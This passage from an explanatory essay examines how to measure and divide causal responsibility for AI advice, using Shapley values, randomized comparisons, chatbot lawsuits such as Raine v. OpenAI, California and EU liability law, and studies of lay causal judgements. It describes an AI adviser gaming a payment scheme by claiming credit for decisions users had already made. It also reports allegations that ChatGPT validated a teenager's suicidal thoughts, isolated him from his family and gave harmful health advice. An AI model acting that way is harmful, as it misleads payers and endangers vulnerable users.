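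Shapley's rule would remove both rewards if the baseline were accurate. But an AI adviser often has more information than whoever estimates the baseline. For example, a user might tell the AI that they have already decided to join a pension scheme. If the payer's records suggest that the user is undecided, the AI could recommend the scheme and earn credit for a choice the user had already made.

Paying for the difference in outcomes between randomly chosen groups would prevent this. Suppose the AI picks 1,000 people to advise and the payer randomly withholds the advice from half of them. If everyone on the list has already decided, the two halves will act alike on average and the AI will earn nothing. The payer pays for the advice's total effect and doesn't have to divide credit for any one person's decision. This method still rewards persuasion, so the payer must choose an outcome that is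 good for the person being advised.

### How far the comparison with AI advice goes

Ads and AI advice both reach people who may already be leaning towards a choice, and other influences act on those people before the outcome. The Facebook studies are therefore a reason for caution about using chatbot records to estimate the effect of advice. Facebook ran the system that decided who saw each ad, yet more than 5,000 facts per person were not enough to estimate the ads' effects reliably. People usually decide for themselves when to consult a chatbot, often for reasons that no record contains.

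Experiments are much easier in advertising than with AI advice. Facebook can show someone in the control group another company's ad with little harm, but a chatbot that refused to answer a medical question might harm the person asking. Comparing two versions of an answer would often be more reasonable, although this wouldn't measure the effect of having no advice.

Purchases are also easier to observe than recoveries. When a customer reaches an order confirmation page, code on the page automatically reports the purchase. Nothing similar reports a patient's recovery, and the patient may never tell the chatbot. The typical Facebook experiment also had more than 700 times as many people as the Kenyan clinic trial had patients.

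The Facebook experiments also give reason for caution about judging advice by an early proxy, such as whether users book a doctor's appointment. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as page views and 5% for final steps such as purchases. If advice follows the same pattern, it could increase appointments much more than recoveries.

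## Lawsuits over chatbot advice

In a lawsuit over chatbot advice, a court must decide whether the advice caused the harm and, if other things caused it too, who pays how much. Facebook can measure an ad's effect by withholding the ad from randomly chosen people, but a court has only one person's history to work from. The best-known such suit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, over a death that a family blames on ChatGPT.

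### What each side says in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The following are the two sides' claims, not court findings.

According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by his parents' law firm, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. His parents allege that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, drew him away from his family and discussed methods of suicide with him. They blame deliberate design choices, including a memory for personal details, a humanlike manner and a tendency to agree with users.

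They also blame changes to ChatGPT's rules. They say that in 2022 the rules required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. They allege that OpenAI replaced this requirement in May 2024 with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and weakened the rules again in February 2025. According to the complaint, Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

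This before-and-after comparison is open to confounding. Weaker rules might have led Adam to write more often and more darkly, but so could a worsening state of mind. The alleged rule change is more useful as a baseline. The parents can compare the ChatGPT that Adam used with an earlier version that, by their account, would have refused, instead of having to imagine a world without chatbots.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports another of the family's claims, that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide. This claim bears more on what OpenAI could have known, which matters for blame, than on what caused his death.

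OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 response, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also pointed to other causes:

- **Earlier risk:** Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he used it.
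- **Other people:** according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.
- **Adam's own conduct:** Futurism quotes OpenAI's argument that, if anything can be called a cause, his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI replies in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context.

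The argument about earlier risk could mean that Adam would have died even without ChatGPT, in which case the chatbot was not a but-for cause of his death. It could also mean that he was unusually vulnerable to what ChatGPT wrote, in which case his vulnerability and the chatbot may both have been necessary. The second reading helps OpenAI much less, because American injury law generally does not excuse defendants on the ground that the victim was unusually vulnerable. Evidence that he had suicidal thoughts before using ChatGPT is compatible with both readings.

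The 100 or more suggestions to seek help don't settle the matter either, because some replies may have protected him while others harmed him. Determining causation requires comparing the whole series of conversations with the baseline, which can't be done by counting the good replies.

### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 a judge granted a request to coordinate the Raine case with eleven others, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. The order halted all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request concerned deaths.

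By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can generally win such a case by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death.

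An earlier case against another company ended without a ruling on causation. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed. That decision did not establish that the chatbot had caused his death, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

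Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026. A settlement sets no precedent. The amount also reflects legal costs, publicity and each side's fear of losing, so even a published figure would not measure how much the chatbot contributed.

### What counts as a substantial factor

In California, the Raines must show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) traces this test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 decision by the state's supreme court. A family had taken a 12-year-old boy to a lake, where he drowned. The jury received an instruction based on the but-for test and found that the family had been negligent, but that the negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death.

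The supreme court disapproved of that instruction, partly because it worried that jurors would take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. That reading would be especially unfair to plaintiffs suing over advice, which may come months before the harm.

Under California's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. The judge can add a sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. This optional sentence applies the but-for test, so judges should leave it out when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm.

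Suppose the drug in version 1 of the treatment example had injured the patient instead of curing them. The AI's recommendation and the doctor's own judgement were each enough for the prescription, so a jury could treat both as substantial factors, similar to the result under the NESS test. Version 2 is less clear because the doctor's judgement was only a backup, so the exception for two active causes doesn't obviously apply. A jury that heard the extra sentence might conclude that the patient would have taken the drug anyway, and so clear the AI's maker.

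The substantial-factor test sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", and jurors answer yes or no. A factor that barely qualifies as substantial therefore gets the same answer as one that dominated the outcome.

### A person's own choice

Advice leads to harm only through somebody's decision. In law, an intervening act is a later act that contributes to the harm. It is a superseding cause if it is independent or unexpected enough to free the earlier party from liability.

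In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court applied this idea to suicide. A negligent defendant is not liable if the person could still understand and control what they were doing, because the suicide is then an independent act. The defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that led to an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. Defendants who intended to cause serious distress can be held liable more easily, if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

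That rule divides people into those who could control themselves and those who couldn't, although a person in crisis may have partial control. Courts can also consider the defendant's duty, because a defendant usually can't escape liability by blaming an act it had a duty to guard against. If chatbot makers have a duty to protect users who may be suicidal, a user's suicide is what that duty exists to prevent. The main questions are then whether the duty exists and whether the company met it.

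A person's choice also matters less when bad advice has misled them. Hart and Honoré, whose work the NESS test builds on, thought that an act normally breaks the causal chain only if it is free, deliberate and informed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Someone who follows such a schedule in good faith chooses to take fewer pills without choosing the result. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the reduction contributed to the woman's death.

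Advice can also do harm by delaying other help. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT's health advice made him put off medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Even if he proves the advice caused the delay, he will need evidence of what earlier treatment would have achieved.

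A defendant has a stronger argument when a third person's crime caused the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The lack of a duty could defeat the claim even if ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected a claim against church counsellors over a young man's suicide because they had no legal duty to refer him to a professional.

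Under a California law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can no longer defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously (California Legislature, 2025). It can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and present evidence that others were at fault. So OpenAI can't argue that ChatGPT's independent choice broke the chain of causation, but it can still argue that a human user's choice did.

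### Percentages of fault

When a jury finds that several parties caused an injury, the loss must be divided among them. American courts once tended to award nothing to a claimant who was partly at fault. Most states now reduce the award instead, a system known as comparative fault or comparative responsibility. California adopted it in 1975 and extended it to defective products in 1978.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends dividing liability in two steps. If the evidence shows that different people caused different parts of the damage, the court first separates those parts. For example, if one driver breaks a woman's arm and another later breaks her leg, each driver is liable for one injury. The court then uses the parties' shares of responsibility to divide any part that has several causes and can't be separated further.

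Causation matters mostly in the first step. In the second, when juries assign percentages of responsibility, the Restatement tells them to consider how risky each person's conduct was, what the person knew or intended, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. A reckless party can therefore receive a much larger percentage than a careless one, even if the harm would not have happened without the conduct of both.

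In a made-up case, a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the user ignores a printed warning, and a pharmacist fails to question the order. The user is injured, which would not have happened without all three mistakes. The user's economic damages (medical bills and lost earnings) are $600,000, and a jury values the pain and suffering at $300,000. The jury assigns 50% of the fault to the chatbot's maker, 30% to the pharmacist and 20% to the user.

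California makes defendants jointly liable for economic damages, so the user can collect the full amount of those damages from either the maker or the pharmacist. Each defendant owes only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. After a 20% reduction for the user's fault, the two defendants jointly owe $480,000 in economic damages. The maker also owes $150,000 for pain and suffering, and the pharmacist owes $90,000.

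| Measure | Chatbot's maker | Pharmacist | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | A cause | A cause | A cause |
| Shapley value, from causation alone | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Jury's percentages of fault | $450,000 | $270,000 | $180,000 |
| Final cost if the pharmacist can't pay | $630,000 | $0 | $270,000 |

If the pharmacist has no money, the maker pays 70% of the total damage, which is more than its 50% share of the fault and more than twice its one-third Shapley share. The maker pays this much because joint liability makes it bear most of the risk that another defendant can't pay, not because the jury found it 70% responsible.

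### Dividing damages by Shapley value

The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey proposed tying these divisions more closely to causation. *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013) applies Shapley's rule to the people who caused an injury, and sets the value of each group of them at the damage its members would have caused without the others. Their article *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) compares this approach with American law.

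They pay particular attention to injuries that follow one another. Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice about a burn leads to $60,000 of damage, and a clinic's careless treatment of the burn adds $40,000. Without the bad advice, the patient would never have gone to the clinic. The values are therefore:

- Chatbot's maker alone: $60,000
- Clinic alone: $0
- Both: $100,000

If the maker joins first, it adds $60,000 and the clinic adds $40,000. If the clinic joins first, it adds nothing and the maker adds $100,000. Averaging the two orders gives

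Maker: ½ × ($60,000 + $100,000) = $80,000
Clinic: ½ × ($40,000 + $0) = $20,000

The maker alone pays the first $60,000, and the two split the additional $40,000, which took both of them to cause. This division closely matches the Restatement's two steps.

Dehez and Ferey also use these values to set limits on a reasonable division. No party should pay less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage that would have disappeared without it. The maker should therefore pay between $60,000 and $100,000, and the clinic between nothing and $40,000. Within these limits, a court can consider fault. If the clinic's conduct was three times as bad as the maker's, a weighted version of the Shapley value assigns the clinic three quarters of the additional $40,000, so the clinic pays $30,000 and the maker $70,000.

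The proposal has the advantage of making a court state its causal assumptions openly, whereas a jury need not explain the percentage it assigns. But it also requires the court to estimate damage in situations that never happened. Medical records may show how much the clinic worsened a burn. It is much harder to estimate how likely Adam Raine was to die without ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT but different responses from other people.

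Advice creates a further difficulty, because the person who follows it is nearly always a necessary cause. If we include that person as a player and bad advice is the only other cause, the unweighted rule assigns half the damage to each. For example, an eight-year-old poisoned by berries that a chatbot said were safe would be responsible for half the damage.

We could avoid that by giving the child no weight or by leaving the child out of the game. Either choice is a judgement that the child was not at fault. In a case with one adviser and one user, this judgement determines nearly all of the result, and averaging over orders affects it very little. The method is more useful when several companies or professionals contributed to different parts of the damage.

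### Europe's new presumption

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, changes the rules about who must prove causation. It replaces a law from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation under the directive without showing that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its introductory text names AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The harm it covers includes death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. A chatbot released before the deadline normally stays under the old rules, but a substantial later update can count as a new release.

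Bad advice may still be a difficult case, because the introductory text also states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended treating pain with grated horseradish. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the old directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

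A chatbot's maker might argue that its answers are information too. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced the answer, not in the answer. That argument is stronger against a chatbot that generates new advice for each user than against a newspaper that prints one column for all its readers, but courts have yet to rule on it.

Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive relaxes this requirement in two main ways. First, a court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Second, it must presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

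1. Proof is excessively difficult for the claimant, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence.
2. The claimant shows that the defect or the causal link, whichever is in question, is at least likely.

The introductory text gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The doubling rule in the American implant cases instead put the burden on claimants, who lost if they couldn't produce strong enough group data.

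A presumption of causation decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Suppose 100 people bring similar claims, each with a 60% chance of having been harmed by the product, and the manufacturer can't disprove any of the claims. If the courts presume causation, the manufacturer pays all 100 in full, although the product probably harmed about 60. If the courts instead require proof that nobody can supply, the manufacturer pays none of them. Neither result means that the product contributed 100% or 0% to any one injury.

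The rules for damage with several causes don't measure each cause's contribution either. If a third party's act also contributed to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. If the injured person was at fault, a court may reduce the payment or refuse it. Two companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, and national law governs how they later divide the payment between them.

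The directive does allow for long delays. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### How ordinary people divide causation

Juries in American civil trials usually decide the percentages of fault, so the damages a company owes can depend on how ordinary people think about AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, examines how people think about AI's causal role in five online studies of British and American participants. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each.

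All five studies use a story in which someone's bank account is hacked and money disappears. Participants rated how far each party caused the loss on a separate scale from 0 to 100. They also rated blame, how far each party could have foreseen the loss, and how likely it would have been without that party. The researchers varied who gave the instruction, how specific it was and who carried it out:

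| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking | Causal rating of instructor | Causal rating of hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money | Human | AI | 51 | 80 |
| Make money by hacking banks | Human | AI | 82 | 62 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 25 | 92 |
| Make money by hacking banks | AI | Human | 57 | 83 |

In the third row, which is the closest to general advice, an AI suggests a harmless goal and a human chooses a harmful way to reach it. Participants rated the human at about 92 and the AI at about 25. They rated each party on a separate scale, so these figures are not shares and need not add up to 100.

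When the AI also specified the hacking, its rating rose to 57, but the human's was still higher. In the second row, participants gave the human a higher rating for ordering the crime than the AI for committing it, so they didn't simply blame whoever acted last. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, and so more like a tool carrying out a command.

The but-for test doesn't explain these ratings. When the instruction specified the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about as likely without the human as without the AI, but they still rated the human as more of a cause.

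Adding a developer lowered participants' causal ratings of the human user but hardly changed those of the AI. In one version, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. In another, the developer hadn't done the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both. If jurors reason the same way, bringing the developer into the story could help a user more than it helps the developer.

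The human's rating also depended on how the story listed the parties. In one study, where the human asked only for money, participants gave the human an average rating of 25 when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The average was 51 when the story described a single AI, although the human did the same thing in both versions. Counting one company as two can shift Shapley shares in a similar way, but that shift follows from the arithmetic, whereas participants could have left the human's rating unchanged.

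These studies give only limited guidance about the chatbot suits. They all concern bank hacking, in stories that state what each party did, and none involves a vulnerable person harmed by following advice. But the difference between general and specific instructions resembles the dispute in the Raine case. The parents stress how detailed and personal ChatGPT's replies were, while OpenAI stresses what Adam brought to the conversation and how he used the product.

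In an earlier experiment on assistants that only give warnings, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023, *Intelligence Brings Responsibility*) asked 940 people to judge a human driver who was helped by an AI that spoke, an AI that gave signals by touch, or an instrument without AI. Participants regarded even the AI assistants as mere tools, yet they held them partly responsible for what happened, which they did not do with the ordinary instrument.

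The AI assistants also got more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed. Whether the driver crashed depended on what they managed to do after the warning. This is a reason to be careful about success stories, since people may credit an AI generously for a good result that depended on somebody else's skill. It also suggests that a measure of credit based on ordinary judgements need not match the corresponding measure of blame.

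Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) studied longer sequences of decisions in *Towards a Computational Model of Responsibility Judgments in Sequential Human-AI Collaboration*. They simulated journeys in which a human and an AI shared the driving, and asked people how responsible each was for the result. Their model predicted these judgements from how unexpected an action was and what would have happened if the human or AI had acted differently.

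Both considerations mattered, but participants also cared about how much each agent had actually contributed. In the 2013 team experiments, people likewise considered more than whether someone's action was decisive. In version 2 of the treatment example, a jury that thinks like these participants would probably assign more responsibility to the AI than to the doctor's unused opinion, whereas a Shapley value based on outcomes alone would not.
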